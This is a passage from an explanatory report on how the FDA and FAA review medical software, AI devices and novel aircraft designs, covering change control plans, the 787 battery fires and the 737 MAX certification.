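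The programme is also small. Outside reviewers handled 67 of the submissions that the FDA accepted in the 2025 fiscal year, and two of the nine organisations have received almost all the work since 2022. It is not especially fast either. The FDA is supposed to decide within 30 days of receiving a file from an outside reviewer, but in 2025 the whole process, including the reviewer's work, took 141 days on average.

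### Software that needs no review

Some clinical software never reaches a reviewer. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain programs that advise health professionals from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on January 29 to replace a version from three weeks earlier, explains the four conditions that a program has to meet:

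- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a published guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

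IDx-DR would not qualify because it analyses images. A program that lists possible treatments for an irregular heartbeat, based on a diagnosis already in the patient's record, could qualify if it explained its suggestions well enough.

The 2026 guidance also relaxed the FDA's treatment of software that gives one answer instead of a list. The agency still regards such software as a device, but it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. This policy is called enforcement discretion. The FDA's examples show how a small change can bring a program back under its supervision:

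| Left alone | Still regulated |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and earlier prescriptions | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose an infection |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |
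| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |

The kind of data and the urgency of the decision are sensible proxies for risk, since a doctor with a week to decide can check a recommendation more carefully than one with a minute. But neither measures how often the software is wrong, so an inaccurate heart-risk calculator could go on sale without the review that an accurate image reader would still need.

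The exemption relies heavily on doctors to catch the software's mistakes. The FDA recommends that makers describe their data, methods and test results in plain language, which should help a doctor spot an obvious mistake. But doctors don't have time to repeat the validation of a statistical model while seeing patients. People also tend to trust automated advice too much, probably more so when the program has often been right before.

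Lawyers disagree about how much the guidance changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes a softer position on single recommendations but the same overall approach. The law firm also notes that critics of the 2022 version thought it imposed conditions that Congress never wrote. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, see a larger shift. The new version dropped the 2022 statement that any risk score for a specific disease was grounds for regulation. They consider much of the FDA's earlier caution excessive, but they ask whether the agency has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, and they object that it made these changes without public comment.

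The FDA also revised its policy on wellness products on January 6. It had earlier warned WHOOP, the maker of a wearable that estimates blood pressure, that such a measurement was "inherently associated" with diagnosing disease. The new policy allows a non-invasive sensor to report blood pressure without FDA review, although the wearer may still treat the number as a medical reading. To qualify, the maker must present the measurement only as a wellness feature, make no medical claims and validate any figures that resemble clinical ones.

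Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can start enforcing its device rules on these programs if they turn out to be dangerous. But the unenforced rules include those on keeping records and reporting problems, so the agency may hear little about the mistakes that would give it a reason to act.

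## How does the FDA handle software that changes after clearance?

FDA clearance covers the version of a program that the maker submitted. Software companies often release updates, and a program that learns from data can change each time its maker retrains it. A new version may be better on average but worse for some patients, and the test results for the old version can't rule that out.

As of December 2024, AI devices on the market were "locked," according to Healthcare Dive, meaning their algorithms couldn't change by themselves. The manufacturer can still retrain a locked algorithm and release a new version, but may need the FDA's permission first.

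### When a change needs a new submission

The maker first decides whether a change needs to go back to the FDA, using rules that the agency summarises in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). If the device has a 510(k) clearance, the maker must file again before making a major change to the intended use or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The rules are stricter for a device with premarket approval. Any change that affects its safety or effectiveness normally needs approval, even if the effect is not significant. The maker records smaller changes in its own files.

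These rules are easy to apply to a redesigned login screen but hard to apply to retraining, which can change the program's answer for any patient. A cautious maker would file a submission for each change and wait for the review, or might save up improvements for one large submission while doctors kept using the worse version. California avoids this delay for driverless cars by letting manufacturers make routine software updates without a new application. The FDA has instead tried judging the company rather than each product, and approving changes in advance.

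### The Pre-Cert pilot

In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert. The FDA planned to examine how a company designed, tested and maintained its software, and to "precertify" the company if it met quality standards. A precertified company might then submit less information about each new product, or in some cases skip the review before sale. More than 100 companies expressed interest, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They agreed to site visits and to share the measures they used to develop and monitor their software.

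The argument for this was reasonable. Much of a software submission describes the company's general methods, such as how it tracks bugs, which are the same for all its products, so reviewing them again for each one wastes time. Modern software can also report malfunctions as they happen, so a company's own data can reveal problems that a single review before sale would miss.

FDA staff carried out "excellence appraisals", in person and remotely, in which they interviewed engineers, clinicians and managers and looked at the company's data. They found that data on how well a company's processes worked told them more than its written procedures did. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the final report, lists nine categories of measures:

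- complaints
- data quality
- defects
- device activations and whether people use the product as intended
- regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken something else
- releases
- rollbacks to an earlier version
- services, such as the share of time the product is working
- security

The categories covered about 250 measures, which overlapped because companies used different names and formulas for similar things. The measures included defects per thousand lines of code and complaints per unit sold.

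The agency then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of an ordinary submission. For products they had already reviewed, its staff first replaced some of the software documents with a summary of the appraisal. Short summaries worked worst, because they raised more questions than they answered. The report concludes that reviewers needed either a full account of the appraisal or a bare statement that the company had passed, which they would not be expected to check.

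For new products, the FDA planned to compare a "mock" Pre-Cert package with a normal De Novo review, which would still decide whether the product could go on sale. But few suitable products came up, and the agency concluded that this wasn't the best way to test the idea.

The pilot ended in September 2022. The FDA had found that an appraisal could not replace the review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk products. It needed more work even to identify any low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. This is unsurprising, because a disciplined company whose software has few bugs can still train a program on data from the wrong patients.

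### Why the FDA asked for new powers

According to the report, much of the difficulty came from the law. Federal paperwork rules require an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more parties, so the pilot was limited to nine participants. The FDA also could not make those nine provide more information than existing law already required.

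De Novo classification also caused a problem, because its special controls cover every later device of the same type. Controls that the FDA designed for the pilot would also have applied to competitors that had never taken part. The FDA concluded that it needed legislation to run such a programme, and suggested that the new route could supplement the existing ones.

Even if new legislation had given the FDA full legal authority, the agency might still not have known what score a company needed to pass. It had deliberately started the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and it admitted that the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. A commentator quoted in RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot* thought the agency had wanted a manufacturing-quality rule "on steroids" for digital health, because testing a product can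 reveal only so much about its quality.

### Approving a change before it happens

Three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power, which the agency had first proposed in 2019. Under 21 U.S.C. § 360e–4, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new submission. The device must be safe and effective without the changes, and a device cleared through 510(k) must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

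The law on predetermined change control plans covers all types of device, but the FDA's first final guidance on them, issued in December 2024, was for AI. Under the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan still has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The guidance isn't binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

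One of the FDA's examples is a program that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves the suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Suppose the first version catches 90% of misplaced tubes, and the maker wants to retrain it as more images become available. With invented numbers, its plan might work like this:

1. **Describe the change.** The maker will retrain the same model up to twice a year, on new X-rays from the same kinds of patients. Staff will check each version before releasing it to every hospital.
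2. **Fix the method and the pass mark.** The maker will set aside 200 X-rays of misplaced tubes, from hospitals that supplied no training data, and keep them away from the developers. A new version must catch at least 180 of them and raise no more false alarms than the original on a separate set of correctly placed tubes. If it fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it.
3. **Assess the impact.** The maker considers what could go wrong. If most of the new images come from large hospitals, for example, the program might get worse at reading X-rays from small ones. The maker explains how its tests would detect this, and how several changes might interact.

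The protocol also has to cover how the maker will tell hospitals about an update and monitor the program afterwards. The FDA reviews the whole plan before it authorises the device. If the FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan, the FDA can still authorise the device without one.

A fixed pass mark prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each product only has to resemble the one before. The tenth version of the feeding tube program would have to catch as many tubes as the second. The FDA also recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent one. Under the statute, a competitor can't use a version changed under a plan as its predicate unless that version has since gone through its own review.

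But a maker can pass by luck if it tries often enough. A version that really catches only 87% of misplaced tubes has about a 12% chance of catching at least 180 out of 200. If the maker tests five such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one will pass is nearly 50%. If it reuses the same images, its developers can gradually learn what the test contains. The FDA asks makers how they will guard against this, but a good plan should also limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark after a failure.

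*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes how a real plan was used to update Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Under the plan, the new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets that the maker had set for the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the researchers had to check that the program had not become worse for particular groups of patients.

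### What falls outside the plan

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. They must keep the device within its intended use. The agency's hypothetical examples show where it draws the line:

| Program | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity close to the original | Predicting instability before it starts |
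| Skin lesion analysis for primary care | Adding smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using heat-sensing cameras, or giving results directly to patients |
| Feeding tube check | Catching more misplaced tubes, or working with more X-ray machines | Looking for collapsed lungs |
| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the maker judges the results by a different reference standard |

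In the last example, the maker made the change it had promised but could not follow the agreed method, so the FDA's earlier review no longer covered the change. Ignoring a plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop the company.

However, the agency might not find out quickly. The maker runs the tests and keeps the results in its own quality records, and the FDA doesn't intend to re-review changes that followed the plan, so each update depends on a form of self-certification. This is much stronger than the certificate a driverless car company signs in California, because the FDA has agreed to the test and the pass mark in advance and can later check the maker's records against them.

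The hardest case is a program that updates itself as it collects data. The FDA will consider plans for such programs. It suggests that makers limit how far the automatic changes can go and discuss the plan with reviewers before applying.

Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised that year (16.7%), and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. The final guidance came out only in December, so most of those makers had to rely on a draft, and the share may well have risen since. The FDA has also drafted guidance on plans for other kinds of device, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version among its top priorities. An international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for agencies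 that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Software that can write anything

A change control plan works best when the maker can define a correct answer. If a program checks whether a feeding tube is in the right place, a reviewer can count its mistakes. A generative AI program that talks to patients can give so many different answers that nobody can list them all in advance. Its maker may also build it on another company's model, which that company can change on its own schedule.

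Testers can still have doctors grade a sample of conversations. But even if the doctors find no dangerous answers in 3,000 conversations, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Real patients may also ask things the testers never thought of. A maker could make the problem easier by restricting the program to approved answers, but it would then lose much of the benefit of generative AI.

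The FDA took these problems to the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, in November 2024. The agenda covered evidence before sale, risk management and monitoring after sale. At its second meeting, in November 2025, the committee considered generative AI for mental health.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked the public about much the same subjects in a discussion paper. The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A program that gives patients general information would presumably rank low on both scales, and one that can order treatment would rank high. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports this approach but wants the FDA to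 refine it.

The two scales should help the agency decide how much evidence to demand, but they don't define a good test of an open-ended program or specify how many bad answers are too many. The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and in October its officials were still discussing possible frameworks with their British counterparts. The FDA's public list of AI devices still included no generative AI products in September.

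## How does the FAA certify an aircraft design that its rules did not foresee?

The FAA can write a new safety rule, called a special condition, for a single aircraft design, whereas the FDA's special controls cover every later device of the same type. New aircraft often need such rules. Boeing's 787 airliner, which the FAA certified in 2011, had special conditions for its lithium-ion batteries and 13 other subjects. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the batteries passed and why they shouldn't have.

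### From application to certificate

An aircraft design normally has to meet the airworthiness rules in force on the date the company applies for type certification, which keeps the requirements fairly stable while engineers design the aircraft. The FAA and the company then agree on the certification basis, the full list of requirements for that design. They work through difficult points in issue papers, which record the problem, each side's position and the outcome.

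An issue paper known as the G-1 sets the certification basis. *FAA Establishes Certification Basis For Electra EL9* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FAA closed the G-1 for the EL9, a nine-passenger hybrid-electric aircraft, and its maker, Electra, could start planning how to show compliance.

The FAA's remedy depends on the kind of gap in its rules. If a design doesn't meet a requirement but makes up for it in another way, the agency can make a finding of equivalent safety. For example, an emergency exit might be narrower than the rule allows but open so quickly that just as many people get out in time. The FAA has also let manufacturers use these findings to follow system-safety rules that it had proposed but not yet adopted.

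*Electric Aircraft* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a special condition for an electric engine made by Safran. The FAA's engine rules had no adequate standard for high-voltage wiring between a motor and its controller, so the agency required Safran to protect that wiring against electrical discharges that could start a fire. The engine still had to meet all the ordinary rules that applied to it.

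When a whole aircraft fits no category, section 21.17(b) of the federal aviation rules lets the FAA treat it as a "special class" and assemble requirements from the rules for other categories, adding new criteria where necessary. The criteria for Joby Aviation's air taxi, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises on wings, include parts of the standards for small aircraft, engines and propellers.

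Once the company knows the requirements, it writes a certification plan for showing that the design meets each one, for instance by test, calculation or inspection. The FAA has to approve these methods, which are called the means of compliance. The company then carries them out, and late in the process FAA pilots fly the aircraft. If the design meets every requirement and the FAA finds no other feature that makes it unsafe, the company gets its certificate. Boeing waited more than eight years for the 787's certificate.

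The stages overlap in practice. The FAA approved Boeing's first plan for the 787's electrical system in December 2005, 21 months before it finished the special conditions for the battery. But the overall effect is to turn one open question into a list of closed ones:

| Stage | Question | Answer for the 787 battery |
|---|---|---|
| Issue paper | Do the existing battery rules cover lithium-ion cells? | No, because these cells are more likely to overheat uncontrollably and some contain flammable liquid |
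| Special conditions | What must the design do? | Meet nine requirements, one of which is to rule out uncontrolled heating |
| Certification plan | What evidence will count? | A safety assessment and a set of qualification tests |
| Tests | Did the battery pass? | Yes. It stayed stable, for example, during 25 hours of overcharging at 158°F |

A reviewer at the last stage has a much easier job than a California official who must decide whether a driverless car is safe, because the FAA and the company have already agreed on what counts as a pass. The company can't choose a flattering benchmark after it sees the results. But if they overlook a danger when writing the criteria, no test will cover it, and the only remaining protection is the general finding that nothing makes the aircraft unsafe.

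The applicant also participates fully when the FAA writes the special conditions its design must meet. This is sensible, because the applicant's engineers know the design best. Outsiders can comment before the conditions become final, but only one organisation did so for the 787 battery.

### How often can a part fail?

For most aircraft systems, the FAA sets the permitted probability of a failure according to how bad its consequences would be. Software gets a level instead, and a higher level demands a more rigorous development process. These are the usual categories for large airliners:

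| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft and many deaths | Below 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | Below 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | Below 1 in 100,000 | C |
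| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or some extra work for the crew | Below 1 in 1,000 | D |

The limit of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation in the FAA's guidance. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The guidance assumes that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic. If each happens less than once in a billion hours, together they happen less than once in ten million, no worse than the historical record. The number 100 is fairly arbitrary, but the method gives reviewers a benchmark based on what aviation had already achieved. California could derive a benchmark for driverless cars from human crash rates in much the same way.

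Nobody can test an aircraft for long enough to demonstrate such a low rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a battery catches fire if its charger fails to limit the voltage and a separate monitor fails to disconnect it. If the charger fails once in 100,000 hours and the monitor is out of order one time in 10,000 (both numbers are invented), the battery will catch fire about once in a billion hours. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that the engineers have thought of every way a battery can catch fire. The FAA also advises that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

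Software has no parts with known failure rates, so the industry standard, DO-178C, sets objectives for how a team develops and checks the program. It sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. The team must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program applies the brakes only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them, the tests must show that changing either condition alone stops the braking.

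Rigour of this kind is a proxy for safety. The standard warns that a software level doesn't imply any particular failure rate. Careful development is good at catching code that departs from its requirements but much worse at catching requirements that are themselves dangerous, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes later showed.

### The battery rules for the 787

Boeing told the FAA in 2004 that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787. The agency had written its battery rules in 1965 and added to them in 1977 and 1978, after nickel-cadmium batteries began to fail and catch fire more often, mainly in small aircraft. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) for the 787 battery explains that these rules weren't enough because lithium-ion batteries are more prone to thermal runaway, in which a cell's heat drives reactions that heat it further. The FAA also had little experience with these batteries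 in commercial aircraft, but makers of phones and electric cars had already reported safety problems.

The nine requirements covered escaping gas, heat from a short circuit and automatic control of charging, among other things. The second and most important required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The FAA had adopted similar conditions for the Airbus A380 less than a year earlier, so it could reuse part of that work.

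The only comments came from the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, which asked the FAA to require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that the conditions were meant to prevent such fires, and it issued them as proposed.

The FAA had therefore identified the right danger years before the 787 carried passengers, and had written a requirement to address it. The mistakes came later, when Boeing and its suppliers had to show that the battery met the requirement.

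### One nail and 14,000 cells

Boeing classed a battery that vented smoke and fire as a catastrophic failure, and one that vented without fire as hazardous. It concluded that only overcharging could start a fire, so it added protections to keep overcharging to less than once in a billion flight hours. It also considered a short circuit inside a cell, and concluded that the cell would vent smoke, which the aircraft's ventilation could handle, but that thermal runaway would not spread to the other seven cells.

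That conclusion was based mainly on one test. In November 2006 the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through a cell to short-circuit it. The cell heated up and vented, and the adjacent cells got warmer but did not vent. GS Yuasa used an early version of the battery, with no electrical ground connection, at a typical temperature for the aircraft's equipment bay. It did not test at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 158°F or repeat the test on several batteries.

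When investigators later repeated the nail test at 158°F, thermal runaway spread to every cell. Japan's transport safety board also ran three tests. Runaway spread in the two where the battery was grounded, as it is on the aircraft, but not in the one where it was ungrounded.

The 158°F limit was a poor choice. Boeing had set the same maximum temperature for the lithium-ion battery as for the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft, but the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 144°F. Similarity to an approved product was a misleading proxy for safety in this case.

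Boeing also had to estimate how often a cell would vent. GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none of them had vented. Boeing estimated from these data that the aircraft battery would vent about once every ten million flight hours.

The sample may well have been large enough. Each battery has eight cells, so Boeing's figure implies one venting per 80 million cell-hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take 240 million cell-hours without a failure, which 14,000 cells would accumulate in about two years. The problem was the assumption that cells on an aircraft would fail as rarely as cells on the ground. Aircraft batteries undergo repeated altitude changes and deliver heavy bursts of current, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of aircraft and ground use.

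### How far off was the estimate?

On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's airport. The passengers and crew had already left, and one firefighter suffered minor injuries. Nine days later, a battery of the same model vented on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded all US-operated 787s the same day, and authorities in other countries followed.

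The world's 787s had flown less than 52,000 hours by then. At Boeing's estimated rate, the expected number of ventings was

52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

The actual number was two, which is a rate of at least one per 26,000 hours, or about 385 times the estimate. Two events are too few to measure the true rate precisely, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 47 to 1,400 times the estimate. But bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because if the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more ventings in that time would have been about one in 74,000.

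A Boeing representative told investigators that the company had used "state of the art" testing and had never seen thermal runaway spread from one cell to another. In one 2009 test, a battery was accidentally overcharged and only one cell vented. The NTSB replied that none of these tests was designed to find out whether runaway would spread under the worst conditions in service. In its statement of probable cause, which FlightGlobal quotes, the NTSB blamed Boeing for leaving out requirements to limit the effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice the omission.

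FAA engineers and Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency checked the safety assessment and could have noticed the gap. But the assessment did not state Boeing's assumption that runaway would stay in one cell, and no certification document linked each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions and tests. The NTSB thought such links would probably have exposed the gap. A reviewer who traced the second special condition to its evidence would have found no certification test that put a cell into runaway to see what happened.

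In its draft guidance, the FAA also told manufacturers to be more conservative when they couldn't fully justify a critical assumption. Boeing could have assumed the worst case and designed the battery's housing to survive it. The special conditions didn't require a housing that strong, and Boeing added one only after the fires, when it enclosed the battery in a stainless steel case with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft.

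In April 2013, about three months after the grounding, the FAA approved the redesign. It also began working with an industry committee to add a runaway test to the technical standard for aircraft batteries. The committee's members included Boeing and GS Yuasa.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier AI models through a version of the FAA's process, with the regulator and the developer writing a certification basis together while the model is training. The main challenges it lists include writing a complete set of requirements and creating reliable experiments to show that each one is met. These two deserve separate attention because, in the case of the battery, the FAA wrote a good requirement but accepted an experiment that could not show whether the battery met it.

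### Air taxis and the change of route

The FAA spent years deciding which rules should apply to the electric air taxis that several companies are developing, which take off vertically. More than two decades earlier, it had defined a category called powered-lift for aircraft that rise like helicopters and cruise on wings, but it had never written airworthiness standards for it. Developers expected to certify their aircraft as small airplanes, with special conditions for the unusual parts. In April 2022 the FAA told them that it would instead treat the aircraft as a special class of powered-lift. According to Smart Cities Dive, this surprised the developers because agency executives had led them to expect the airplane route.

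The Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA for taking four years to agree on how to certify eVTOL aircraft. Revolution.aero's *DoT audit reports friction within FAA over eVTOL certification pathways* reports that an internal dispute over how to categorise the aircraft lowered some employees' morale and delayed work on operating rules. The FAA disagreed with the inspector general's account of its internal discussions but accepted the recommendations.

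The FAA could reasonably have chosen either route. The airplane rules already existed, and developers had planned around them. But an aircraft that hovers on electric motors can fail in ways those rules don't cover, and the special class gave the FAA more freedom to choose suitable requirements. The worst part for developers was probably that the FAA switched so late, since a company can't sensibly design tests until it knows what they must prove.

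The special-class route has been slow so far. GAO found that by March 2026 the FAA had received 14 applications for electric vertical-takeoff aircraft since 2018, one of which the applicant had cancelled. The FAA had issued final criteria for only two aircraft, Joby's and Archer's. Officials told GAO that the first few projects had taken a lot of work but later ones should be easier. In July 2025 the agency published common guidelines for powered-lift aircraft, which should leave less to negotiate each time, and it is considering permanent standards.

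The industry had hoped to begin commercial flights with pilots on board in 2025, a goal the FAA supported, according to GAO. That target has slipped repeatedly. In *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (November 2025), Joby announced that it had entered the final stage of certification and expected the flight tests for that stage to begin in 2026.

A fixed list of requirements makes progress measurable. In February, *Joby Reports Fourth Quarter 2025 Financial Results* (2026) announced a record 18-point rise in the FAA's progress on the fourth stage. This measure can mislead investors because the last few requirements may be the hardest. In July, Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* reported that Joby was still promising commercial flights by the end of the year.

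By November, both Joby and Archer had moved their first US passenger flights to 2027. Ryan (2026), in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, reports that Joby still had to complete more of its own flight tests and train the FAA's pilots, which it expected to do in the first half of 2027. The pilots cannot begin the flights that count towards certification until then. Joby has not announced a date for its certificate.

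Archer is aiming for limited passenger flights under a "market survey" certificate, which allows demonstrations before full approval. In November its certificate covered only flights from conventional runways. The company had not yet completed a flight with a pilot on board in which the aircraft switched from hovering to flying on its wings.

No vertical-takeoff air taxi earned a type certificate in 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). The FAA's change of certification route only partly explains this, because both companies had known their final criteria since 2024 and still had important flight tests of their own to finish in late 2026. If the FAA had given in to the companies' schedules, it would have approved the aircraft before the companies had finished testing them.

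### Software that learns

Aviation software assurance depends on connecting requirements to code, and machine learning breaks that connection. In an ordinary program, an engineer can point to the lines that warn the crew when the aircraft is too low. A neural network that recognises runways contains millions of numbers set by training, and none of them corresponds to a particular requirement. Testing that every line of its code runs is also nearly useless, because processing a single photograph can run them all.

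The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill this gap with what it calls learning assurance. In a concept paper from 2024, it applies the discipline of software development to the data and the training. A company would:

1. define the operational design domain, such as the airports, weather and light in which the network must recognise a runway;
2. show that its training and test data are accurate and cover that domain;
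3. document how it trained the network, and test it on data that it had kept separate;
4. check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one it tested.

EASA sorts AI applications by how much they leave to the human. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems team up with one, and level 3 systems act with much more independence. The concept paper covers the first two levels and excludes networks that keep learning in service. In November 2025 the agency published a formal proposal based on this work for public comment.

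The FAA's plans are less detailed. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. The agency wants to gain experience with lower-risk uses first and to rely on its existing safety framework and industry standards as far as possible. It also warns against describing AI in human terms, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and use it.

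Neither approach yet provides a way for a network to meet the strictest failure limits by itself. Suppose a runway-recognition network gets 100,000 independent test images right. By the rule of three, it could still be wrong about one image in 33,000. At ten images a second, that is roughly one mistake an hour, while the limit for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion hours.

Engineers can narrow this gap by building other protections around the network. They can design the system to ignore an answer that appears in only one image, check the runway's position against satellite navigation, and leave the decision to land with the pilot. The network's errors then matter much less, as long as something else reliably catches them. Satellite navigation can show that the network has placed the runway two miles from its real position, but it can't detect a truck stopped on the runway.

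## What happens when a company's own engineers do the regulator's checking?

Certifying an airliner takes thousands of technical findings, and the manufacturer's employees make many of them on the FAA's behalf. This practice is known as delegation. Federal law lets the FAA assign qualified private individuals work related to issuing a certificate, including the required examinations, tests and inspections.

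A large manufacturer can hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit of its own employees act for the FAA. The company pays these delegates, but they are supposed to apply the FAA's rules as a government engineer would. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, including 24 engineers. Many of the 1,500 did routine inspections and paperwork. A self-described former delegate in a pilots' forum discussion, *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA* (2020), thought that only 500 to 600 could decide whether a design met the regulations.

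The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans for the 737 MAX, then handed over more as the project went on. According to a news report quoted in the forum, the final share of certification work handed over was 87%.

The FAA defends this system mainly on practical grounds. Its acting administrator, Dan Elwell, told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Congress had also directed the FAA in a 2018 law to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021).

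### New engines on an old design

Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, a design the FAA had first approved in 1967. The MAX's engines differed in size and position from those on earlier 737s, which affected how it flew. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like older models. If the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

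The best account of what happened inside Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on company emails and interviews. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS activated wrongly. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic".

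In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the stabilizer. They noted in their meeting minutes that emphasising a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's FAA delegates agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that the delegate told the FAA about it.

Boeing had designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. But in flight tests the MAX behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 two programme leaders approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabilizer further. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the redesign agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' operations manual.

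Boeing never updated its safety assessment of MCAS to cover the change, because it considered high speed the critical case. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 with software two revisions later than the version Boeing had assessed.

### How Boeing rated the danger

Boeing classed an MCAS malfunction as hazardous rather than catastrophic, so its probability had to be below one in 10 million per flight hour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing reached this figure partly by counting how seldom the aircraft would be flying in the conditions where a malfunction was hazardous. It put that chance at one in 1,000, so the system could meet the limit with a much higher failure rate of its own:

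1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The review panel objected that this was not a standard way to show compliance. The one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance that the panel believed was meant for choosing flight tests.

The classification also depended on how quickly pilots would react. They could control a malfunction if they reacted quickly, but otherwise it could destroy the aircraft. The FAA advises that no single failure should be able to do that, so assuming quick reactions helped Boeing justify a design that could malfunction because of one bad sensor.

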